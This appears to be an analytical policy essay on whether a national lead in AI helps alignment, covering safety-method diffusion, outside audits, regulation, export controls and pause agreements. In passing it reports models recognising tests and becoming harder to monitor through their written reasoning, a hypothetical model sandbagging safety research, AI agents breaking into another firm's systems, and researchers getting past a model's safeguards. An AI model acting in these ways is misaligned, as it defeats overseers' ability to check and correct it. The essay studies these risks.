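A published alignment method is close to what economists call a public good. One developer's use of it doesn't limit anyone else's, and its inventor can't easily keep others from using it. If a researcher in London publishes a way to stop models from deceiving their developers, DeepSeek can read it in Hangzhou the same day. By this argument, the world's total output of safety research matters, but each country's share doesn't.

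The capability threshold is one method that has spread across the Pacific. A developer decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, tests for them, and commits to particular precautions if a model has them. Anthropic adopted it in its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2023, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

In July of that year the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a Chinese version. Zhang and colleagues write that a model approaching a "yellow line" needs stronger protection and more oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" may face limits on release or further development. The lines cover cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. The framework recommends two sets of test questions for biology, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, which American-led teams had published the year before. The Shanghai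 laboratory then used its framework to test models.

The idea spread from a company in San Francisco to a laboratory in Shanghai in about two years, without a treaty. It has had less visible effect on the companies that build China's best models. Seventeen of them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to assess their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, and five more signed an updated version in 2025. But a promise to test is much weaker than a threshold with consequences. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattacks, but it hasn't published the results. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require developers to adopt thresholds, which suggests that publishing the idea has not been enough to get developers to adopt them voluntarily.

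Capability thresholds are also an easy case, because any company can copy the procedure. They help a developer judge when to worry, but not how to align the model. More technical methods may depend on the model, in which case a published paper doesn't give other developers a working tool. A tool that detects deception from a model's internal activity has to be rebuilt for each new model, and a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is useless if the model doesn't write its reasoning down.

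Applying a method also takes money and chips. If a safety method needs a fixed amount of compute equal to 5% of an American developer's total, a Chinese developer with one-seventh as much compute would have to use 35% of its own. Methods that need fewer resources when the developer has less would spread more easily, so a researcher who reduces the resources a method needs may do as much for alignment abroad as one who invents a new method.

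Some developers aren't interested in adopting published safety methods, and national borders are only part of the reason. xAI is a short drive from Anthropic and can read everything it publishes in the original English, yet xAI scored lower on safety than two Chinese companies in the summer of 2026. The public-good argument is therefore right that a method's country of origin matters little once the method is published. But the argument depends on developers publishing their methods and others adopting them.

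### Access to a frontier company

Most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and products anyone can use, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). When a developer lets evaluators see more, a private contract usually sets the terms, and the developer can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what evaluators may publish.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, evaluators rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At the second, evaluators see more confidential material and examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Neither the third nor the fourth level is technically feasible yet.

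METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows what closer access can add. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the company's February report on the risks of automated AI research and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. For example, METR thought a staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

From August to October, METR staff worked from Anthropic's offices on company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Over 11 weeks, with some restrictions on their access, they interviewed about 15 employees and examined staffing, training compute and the performance of released and unreleased models (summarized in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's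 *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had access to a private version of the risk report and a good deal of other internal data, which helped it make a case that a reader of the public version could not easily have made.

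Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's disagreement may have influenced the company, but Anthropic still decided for itself what the finding required it to do.

The same access limited what everybody else could learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but researchers elsewhere have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

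Redacting research to protect a lead puts the time pathway in conflict with the knowledge pathway. As researchers get closer to the frontier, more of their evidence could help a rival build stronger models, so more of it is redacted and other countries can use less of it for safety.

### Does the work have to happen near the frontier?

Much safety research doesn't need a frontier company's permission, because anyone can work on open-weight models. These models are about four months behind the frontier, which is a short delay for a method that researchers will use for years. A university in a country with no frontier developer can invent a better test for deception and try it on a downloaded model.

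Other safety research does depend on working inside an AI developer. Researchers need to see a model's training to find out why it learned to cheat. Outside researchers also learn about failures during internal use, such as the attack on Hugging Face, only afterwards.

Britain has no independently owned frontier developer, but UK AISI can test some models before release. A government can therefore have early access without leading in capability, as long as foreign companies keep granting it. Access isn't enough by itself. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, EconoTimes reported.

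### When AI does the research

Safety researchers are starting to use frontier models as assistants as well as study them, which may tie safety capacity more closely to capability. In the test IFP described, Anthropic's models beat two human researchers by a wide margin on an open safety problem. Amodei thinks current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. METR used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly to analyse data about Anthropic, and the economist Li Gan used Claude to derive and check the algebra in papers about how to slow AI down.

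The same assistants make capability research faster. METR estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current speed-up. The doubling is uncertain. Lorica notes that METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that the figure is 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models.

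AI's effect on alignment depends on whether it speeds up capability research or safety research more. In the earlier example, Aldria's developers are 24 months from a dangerous level of capability and its safety researchers need 30 months. If AI doubles the speed of both, the developers reach that level in 12 months and the safety researchers finish in 15, so the safety work is three months late instead of six. If AI doubles the speed of capability research but makes safety research only 50% faster, the safety work takes 20 months and is eight months late. If AI doubles the speed of safety research alone, the safety work is ready nine months early.

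There is some reason to expect the second case, because AI learns and performs best when it can check whether an answer is right. A researcher trying to make a model train faster gets a clear score, but it is hard to score whether a much stronger model would stay correctable. The safety problem on which Anthropic's models did so well also had a measurable result. Developers could improve the balance by giving safety teams more compute or by turning more safety questions into problems with checkable answers, though the parts of safety that are easy to score may not be the ones that prevent a loss of control.

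Countries behind the leader can share in the gain from AI research assistants as long as leading developers sell their best models or somebody releases a comparable open one. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before selling it, only its own staff can use it for research during that time. The advantage then belongs to the company rather than its country, and British or Chinese safety researchers would get the model later. They would also need to trust it, because a misaligned model could deliberately do poor safety research, and people would find this hardest to notice on problems they couldn't solve themselves.

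### What a month of safety research is worth

Whether more capacity improves alignment depends on how much danger a given amount of research removes. In Gan's models, this is the "safety yield", the protection added by a month of safety research using 5% of a laboratory's compute. At the yield Gan uses, each month of this research makes every later AI model about 8% less dangerous, so halving the danger takes about eight months. If the laboratory put all its compute into safety, it would take about three months.

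Gan (2026) writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, "Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard." The figure in the models is based on the AI Futures Project's judgement rather than observation.

Gan considers a regulator that wants to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below roughly 1% and to delay no new capability by more than 12 months, in case a rival catches up. Without any protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the first limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If the guess about the yield of safety research is right, this takes about 17 months with all compute spent on safety. The regulator has at most 30 months, from an 18-month takeoff plus the 12 months of delay. If the true yield is less than 57% of the guess, no policy can meet both limits.

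The results look good when the yield is high enough. A laboratory could start with only safety research, then do the development it would otherwise have done first. Because its stock of chips keeps growing, a laboratory that starts a year late can follow the same path with one-eighth of its compute instead of half, which leaves more for safety. At the lowest yield for which one version of this policy keeps both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could be sure that Gan's assumed yield was right, it could use a version under which customers lose only about 4%. Measuring the yield would therefore be valuable even if the yield stayed the same.

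Progress in safety research is hard to measure because there have been no catastrophes to count. Researchers can count how often models deceive or disobey people in tests, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A falling rate of deception could mean that safety research is working or that models have become better at recognizing tests.

Countries may also get different results from the same research effort. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) also assumes that the following country's safety research removes danger at half the leader's rate. A follower might do worse than the leader because it has weaker models and less experience, or better because it can read the leader's published work and skip the methods that failed.

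### Why better methods may not make a race much safer

Competition can use up part of the gain from better safety research. When a given month of research removes more danger, each laboratory can go faster at the same level of risk. Gan tests how much three racing laboratories would take advantage of this:

| Safety yield, compared with the baseline | Chance of catastrophe if laboratories don't change speed | Chance of catastrophe once they respond |
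|---|---|---|
| 75% | 86% | 89% |
| 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 125% | 63% | 66% |
| 150% | 51% | 59% |
| 200% | 32% | 44% |

In the rows with a higher yield, the laboratories race faster, but this cancels only between a quarter and a third of the improvement, so better safety research is still well worth having. With a common rule on research shares, the laboratories also speed up when the yield rises by a quarter, but the chance of catastrophe starts at only 6% and falls to 5%.

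The model includes only compute, not researchers, so it can't show what a country gains by doubling the staff of a safety institute. Its baseline also assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date, which recent work on monitoring gives reason to doubt.

Developers often use one AI system to watch another by reading its actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. In May 2026, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), used 25 expert interviews to describe how this oversight could weaken. By December, AISI had evidence from its own tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. AISI's *How AI systems are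 becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that one of the recent failures occurred during the institute's own testing.

OpenAI researchers reached a similar conclusion in November. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what their written reasoning shows. Either ability could leave a monitor with less to read. Better pretraining improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could increase control over written reasoning. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more capable.

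If they are right, some of today's methods for controlling models will work less well on later ones, and safety researchers will have to keep replacing old methods as well as adding new ones. A better-staffed institute would notice the decline sooner, as UK AISI did, but it can't choose how OpenAI or DeepSeek trains the next model. Some of the improvements that make models more useful also contribute to the decline, so a developer that wanted to keep its models easy to monitor might have to accept less capable ones.

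## Standards and regulation

A safety institute can report that a model is becoming harder to monitor, but without legal powers it can't make the developer respond. A government can, if it has a suitable rule and can enforce it on that developer. A lead in standards-setting might therefore mean writing the best rules, getting them adopted abroad, or being able to enforce them on a frontier AI company.

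No government leads in all three. The European Union wrote the most comprehensive AI law, but the companies with the best models are based elsewhere. California is home to several of those companies, but it can fine them only small sums. China can keep a chatbot off the market until it passes a security assessment, but the assessment mostly concerns harmful content.

### What developers have to do

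Zhang and colleagues compare most of the rules in the table below. The law firm Morrison Foerster covers the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives New York's fine for a first violation.

| Rule or pledge | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Start | Covers loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the systemic risks of the most capable models; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Yes |
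| EU code of practice | Adopt a safety framework before putting a model on the market | None of its own; signing is one way to show compliance with the Act | July 2025 | Yes, as one of four named risks |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Yes |
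| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 | Yes |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to the other state laws, plus a yearly independent audit | – | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Probably, given the similarity |
| White House Accord | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | None | September 2026; first deadlines 31 December | Not by name in the dated commitments |
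| China's generative AI measures | Register public chatbots and pass a security assessment before launch | Suspension of the service | August 2023 | No |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | None; it is official guidance | None | September 2024, updated 2025 | Yes |

The state laws address loss of control mainly by requiring each developer to publish and follow a safety framework, but the developer chooses its own thresholds and precautions. The European code is more specific. A developer that signs it must define tiers of risk by measurable capabilities, include at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when it might build a model beyond the highest tier. This gives regulators some warning, although the forecast comes from the company they regulate. None of these rules sets a common level of danger at which every company must stop.

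The details of reporting rules determine which failures regulators hear about. Suppose a company's AI agents break into another firm's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and nobody gets hurt. If the European code covers the model, the developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. SB 53 counts loss of control as a reportable incident only when it kills or injures someone. The developer might still have to report if the model had deceived it in a way that made a catastrophe more likely, but a break-in without such deception could go unreported. Regulators would then miss the mild failures that give the most useful warning.

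The penalties differ even more. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could face a European fine of $300 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than an hour of that company's revenue. The state law may still have some effect, because a court finding that a company broke its own safety rules would embarrass it in front of customers and investors.

The main federal instrument is the White House Accord, which six American companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the original text gave no dates, but that in December the companies agreed to form safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a plan for technical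 controls by the end of the year. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by the end of January, when each company also aims to have a committee of independent board members review its compliance.

The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The Accord also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so it doesn't slow the race the way the common rule does in Gan's model. The Accord could become stricter, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering turning it into binding regulation.

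A company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one, so Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that prevent this and a body that can revoke bad auditors' accreditation. They also warn that changes to an AI system can make parts of an audit misleading within days or weeks. The yearly audits in Illinois could check things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to delay a release, but they would need updates in between to give much information about the newest model.

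### Whether rules change practice

In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The reviewers still thought the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits, and some didn't make clear who could stop a release.

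The timing suggests that the laws had some effect, but not how much. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies had already promised to publish such frameworks, and 12 had done so by December 2025, before any of the state laws took effect. Models were also becoming more dangerous, which gave companies another reason to write more. Eight companies, including all three Chinese signatories, broke the Seoul promise, which is why a legal duty might help. To measure how much it helps, researchers would need similar companies that faced the same technical changes without a deadline.

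Laws like SB 53 could lead developers to promise less, because the state can fine them for breaking their own frameworks. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. The law probably wasn't the main cause, because Anthropic blamed the difficulty of acting alone, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their safeguards depend on competitors before California passed the law. But the incentive to promise less will grow as more states adopt the same approach, unless they also set minimum requirements for frameworks.

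Mistral's last place in the index is weaker evidence than it seems that European regulation doesn't work. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Mistral already had duties under the AI Act by then, but until 2 August the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models for neglecting them.

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so OpenAI and Google have much the same duties there as Mistral. Comparing their scores therefore doesn't show how regulated companies differ from unregulated ones. Mistral's score is, however, evidence against the idea that a company adopts good safety practices just because it has its headquarters in a place with strict rules.

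Mistral says in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the index penalizes open-weight developers, whose customers can build in whatever controls they need. That might excuse a low mark for controlling how people use its models, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no full safety framework, since a company that releases weights can still publish one.

The institute found that the ratings of the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflected the regulatory environment rather than their own initiative. This doesn't establish that regulation made the companies safer, because the reviewers had a summary of Chinese rules and could give a company credit for a duty without checking how well it had carried it out. DeepSeek operates under the same rules but scored about half as much as Z.ai or Alibaba, so something else must explain much of the difference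 between companies.

The finding is more worrying for risks the rules don't cover. If Chinese companies do roughly what officials require, and officials have no binding rule on loss of control, the companies may do very little about it. The reviewers described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity". But if the government introduced a new safety requirement, companies used to following official guidance might adopt it quickly.

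Researchers may soon have better evidence. They could compare developers just above New York's $500 million revenue threshold with those just below it, before and after January 2027, although there may be too few developers to compare. They could also check whether auditors in Illinois find that companies follow their frameworks, because regulators learn little from even a longer framework if nobody knows whether engineers use it.

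### How European rules reach other countries

The EU's influence over American developers comes mostly from its market. A company that wants European customers has to comply with the AI Act, and the possible fine depends on its worldwide revenue. Signing the code of practice is the simplest way to show compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. On the European Commission's first list, from August 2025, xAI had accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta had refused to sign, so it has to show compliance by other means.

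European AI safety rules can spread further than many other European rules because a developer that tests a model for loss of control before selling it in Europe has also tested the model it sells elsewhere. A website, by contrast, can show a privacy notice only to Europeans. Lawyers call this spillover the Brussels effect. It lasts only while European sales are worth the effort of complying. A developer that found the tests too slow could launch elsewhere first, and the rules would then delay access for European customers without making the model safer for everyone else.

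No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list. Chinese companies still fall under the Act if they offer models in the EU, but the Commission has less power over a company with few European customers and no European assets. Open weights make enforcement even harder, because an order to withdraw a model wouldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded.

Rules also spread when lawmakers copy them. The text of New York's law is nearly identical to California's, and both laws build on safety frameworks that companies had written for themselves. According to Zhang and colleagues, those frameworks also informed the European rules. An idea that Anthropic published in San Francisco in 2023 therefore helped shape European law, even though the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI.

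Standards-setting is hard to treat as a separate dimension of leadership. Some of the EU's rules work because American companies had already tried something similar, and those rules matter because the companies sell in Europe. A country with frontier developers can strengthen or weaken standards elsewhere by example. If its companies drop a commitment, as several did with their promises to pause, lawmakers in other countries have a weaker model to copy.

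### Who could stop a dangerous project

Publishing a framework constrains a developer much less than being required to stop. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could take a frontier model off the market in a few hours.

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. The review is voluntary. A week after the signing, Anthropic released Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for selected partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were and even if they worked for the company. Anthropic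 had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

This was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government had seen a report from Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also leads to more refusals of harmless requests.

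The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to find and fix security problems, tell officials about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models, as Stanciuc reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). It also promised government testers early access and a share of its compute. The episode is clearer evidence of a government changing a developer's practice than anything in the safety index, since the new filter followed the order within weeks, but the change was aimed at misuse.

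The order also shows that this power is of limited use for alignment. It applied to foreign nationals, so Anthropic's American staff could legally have kept using the model, and it didn't stop the company from training a stronger one. If the danger had been a model escaping its developer's control, keeping foreign nationals away from it would have done little to help.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected to how the government suspended access to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and calls for a transparent legal process "grounded in technical facts". The company had an obvious interest in restoring access, but its objection is reasonable because a developer can't prepare for a standard it hasn't seen.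 In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models so that Congress and the public could examine it.

The EU has a more orderly process. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require its developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. An American company would then lose its European customers, but it could keep training the model in California.

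China's government can already refuse to let a chatbot launch, and in early 2026 it acted quickly against software already in use. After an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments, central regulators restricted its use in state-owned firms and government agencies, mainly because of data security. China's cybersecurity response centre also warned that the agent could misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important production data. That is a mild case of an AI system acting against its user's intentions, so Chinese officials clearly see AI risk as more than a matter of censorship.

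### A proposal for China's emergency system

Zhang and colleagues want China to build on these powers. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues argue that safety frameworks with capability thresholds fit the first two phases.

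The proposal would add two requirements for registering a chatbot. The company would have to keep a safety policy on file that identified several dangerous capabilities beyond those of its current model and the precautions it would take if a model reached them. The model would also have to pass tests for catastrophic risks, perhaps those the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already developed. In an emergency, the company could cut off access to the model, including for its own staff, and data centres could suspend the hardware running it.

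The proposal is fairly modest, because companies already submit documents and test results before launch. China's current national standard covers 31 risks in areas such as content, discrimination and reliability. A draft from February 2024 had told companies to watch for AI that could copy itself, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons, so the idea isn't new to the officials who write these standards. The national legislature could also put the requirement in an AI law, though it hasn't passed one yet.

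Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds work best for dangers people can foresee and measure, and that companies assessing themselves may underreport problems. Registration also applies only to services offered to the public, so a laboratory could train a dangerous model and use it for its own research without registering.

The same gap exists elsewhere. If an unreleased model started hiding its actions from its testers, and their managers carried on regardless, European regulators would have little to act on until the company offered the model in the EU. Chinese regulators might never receive an application. California does somewhat better, since SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state summaries. But the state's main response would be a fine, which it could seek only if it found out that the company had broken the law.

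A rule could close much of the gap by applying from the start of training, or from the first internal use, instead of from release. The country where the model is being built can best enforce such a rule, because its officials can enter the offices and data centres. For the most capable models, that country is currently the United States, so an American law of average quality would probably do more to reduce this danger than a better European one.

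### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can also use their power over developers to oppose limits on how AI is used. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and in February 2026 designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred the department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. When the export controls followed in June, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that the government now considered it too dangerous to use Anthropic's products itself or to let foreigners use the company's newest models.

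The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was a security risk. An army needs to know that a model it relies on will work during an operation, even if the supplier objects. There is also a democratic argument for the government's position, since voters can remove a president who misuses AI but have no say in who runs Anthropic.

Courts have disagreed about the case. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the government's security argument. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November,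 according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The dispute is mostly about who may use AI and for what, not about whether AI follows instructions. Anthropic was not refusing all military work, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized some of the work it did.

The government's argument still matters for alignment, because a developer's power to alter a model after delivery lets it fix the model when something goes wrong. If customers treat that power as a threat, they may insist on models that the developer can't change, and their own staff would then have to correct any faults. The Pentagon might hire people who could do this, but they would be working on a system they hadn't trained.

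The designation could also discourage other developers from setting limits. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A company that doubted whether its newest model was safe enough for such work would have to weigh the risk of refusing. The government hasn't punished anyone for delaying a model on alignment grounds, and it might well respect a technical warning even if it would reject a moral objection. But a developer can't be sure in advance that officials will see its concern as technical.

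## Whether a lead helps or hinders agreement between rivals

A government can order its own companies to slow down, but it has no authority over developers in another country. A slowdown that lasts longer than the country's lead therefore needs the rival's consent. People disagree about whether a large lead makes that consent easier or harder to get.

### Two views of bargaining from strength

Anthropic writes that the prospects for engaging China on safety are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It also treats a lead as a prerequisite for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states. IFP similarly wants the United States to extend its lead to gain time and leverage. The reasoning is plausible, since a leader has chips and models to offer or withhold and can wait if talks go slowly.

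The opposite view is that a lead hinders agreement. A country that is behind won't accept limits that would keep it there, so it will want to catch up before negotiating, while the leader sees little reason to give anything up. On this view, serious limits become possible only at rough parity, when neither side expects to win.

A very large lead could also frighten the follower. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have sometimes started wars because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They doubt this would happen soon over AI, because leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons.

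The disagreement is partly about what the countries would be agreeing to. Anthropic mostly discusses shared work on risks, and a country that is behind can adopt a safety test without abandoning hope of catching up. A pause in development would be a much larger concession for that country.

### The nuclear precedents

In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority to own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. Under his plan, no great power could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was secretly building its own bomb, wanted the Americans to disarm first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

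By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly level, and they signed two agreements. One limited missile defences, and the other, SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The Soviet Union kept about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States about 1,050, but the Americans had more warheads. SALT II, signed in 1979, set equal overall ceilings, but the US Senate never ratified it.

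This history fits the parity view, but verification had also improved. Baruch was asking a secretive state to admit inspectors, whereas by 1972 each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. Scher notes that arms treaties from SALT I onwards explicitly allow such monitoring and forbid interference with it. Better verification might explain the agreements just as well as parity does.

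However, the weaker side will sometimes sign an agreement if the terms leave it room to catch up or compensate it for staying behind. In 1963 the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground and under water, although the United States had several times as many warheads. Both countries could keep testing underground, so the treaty didn't lock in the Soviet disadvantage. In 1968 many countries began signing a treaty in which they promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks.

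The analogy with AI fails in several ways. AI is much harder to count than missiles. Extra missiles add little once each side can retaliate after an attack, but a small lead in AI might grow if the leader's models speed up its research, which makes parity less stable. On the other hand, if AI might escape its owners' control, unlike nuclear weapons, each country benefits from its rival's caution. That should make agreement easier as long as both governments believe in the danger.

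A frozen arsenal also stays roughly as threatening as it was, but a country that pauses AI development can keep adding chips, so with each month of the pause it could progress faster once it restarts.

### How long a follower needs to catch up

Gan builds a model of AI agreements around this growth in chips. In the model, the follower progresses by doing its own research and by learning from the leader. Its research depends on its chips and on how good its AI models already are. Learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion, closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month.

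A simplified example shows why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. Suppose the leader gains one point of capability a month and is six points ahead, so its lead is six months. The follower also gains a point a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower slows down as the gap shrinks, because there is less left to learn from the leader. After six months, when the follower would have caught up at its original speed, it is still 1.9 points behind and gaining less than half a point a month. It catches up about 12 months after the leader stops.

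With constant research speed, the formula is

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ*,

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. Here *δ* is 0.8 ÷ 6, or 0.133, and *u* is 4, which gives 12.1 months.

In Gan's full model, research accelerates as models improve, but a follower six months behind again needs 12 months. Gan takes that figure from the AI Futures Project as an input and uses it to calculate that diffusion must supply about 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share directly.

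A follower that is six months behind but has the same compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to reach the leader's current level, even if it learns nothing from the leader. It needs less than six months because the leader got there with fewer chips than either country has now. With half the leader's compute, it would need six months. Two rivals that are equally far behind on benchmarks can therefore take very different amounts of time to catch up to where the leader is now.

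A leader can lengthen that time by slowing either source of progress. In the full model, cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months to the 12 months, and halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months.

### Why an agreement has a clock

If both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research, the capability gap stays the same, but in Gan's model compute still doubles every six months. A follower that secretly restarted on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it restarted after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. Gan calls this time the response window, because the leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme within it.

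Whether the countries keep the agreement depends on what each outcome is worth to them. Gan's illustrative values are the same for both:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Cheating is tempting because a side that gets away with it receives 3.2, compared with 2.5 for keeping the agreement. But if the rival catches the cheater in time, both return to the race and the cheater receives only 1.0. With a 32% chance of being caught in time, cheating yields an average of 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement. Inspectors therefore need to catch only about a third of cheaters in time to deter cheating.

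As the response window shrinks, a 32% chance requires more intensive and expensive monitoring. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so it won't pay more than that for inspections. At Gan's assumed price, 1.5 covers enough monitoring as long as the window is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and after that the monitoring costs each country more than it gains from pausing.

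This standard of deterrence is rather low, because a country that cheated would still have a 68% chance of success. Governments that wanted more certainty would have to pay for more monitoring, and the agreement would fail sooner.

Gan varies the assumptions in a planned pause of 36 months:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
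| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Leader expects 60% of control after a race, not 50% | 2.9 |
| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |
| Countries are equal, and a six-month lead would be decisive | Never starts |

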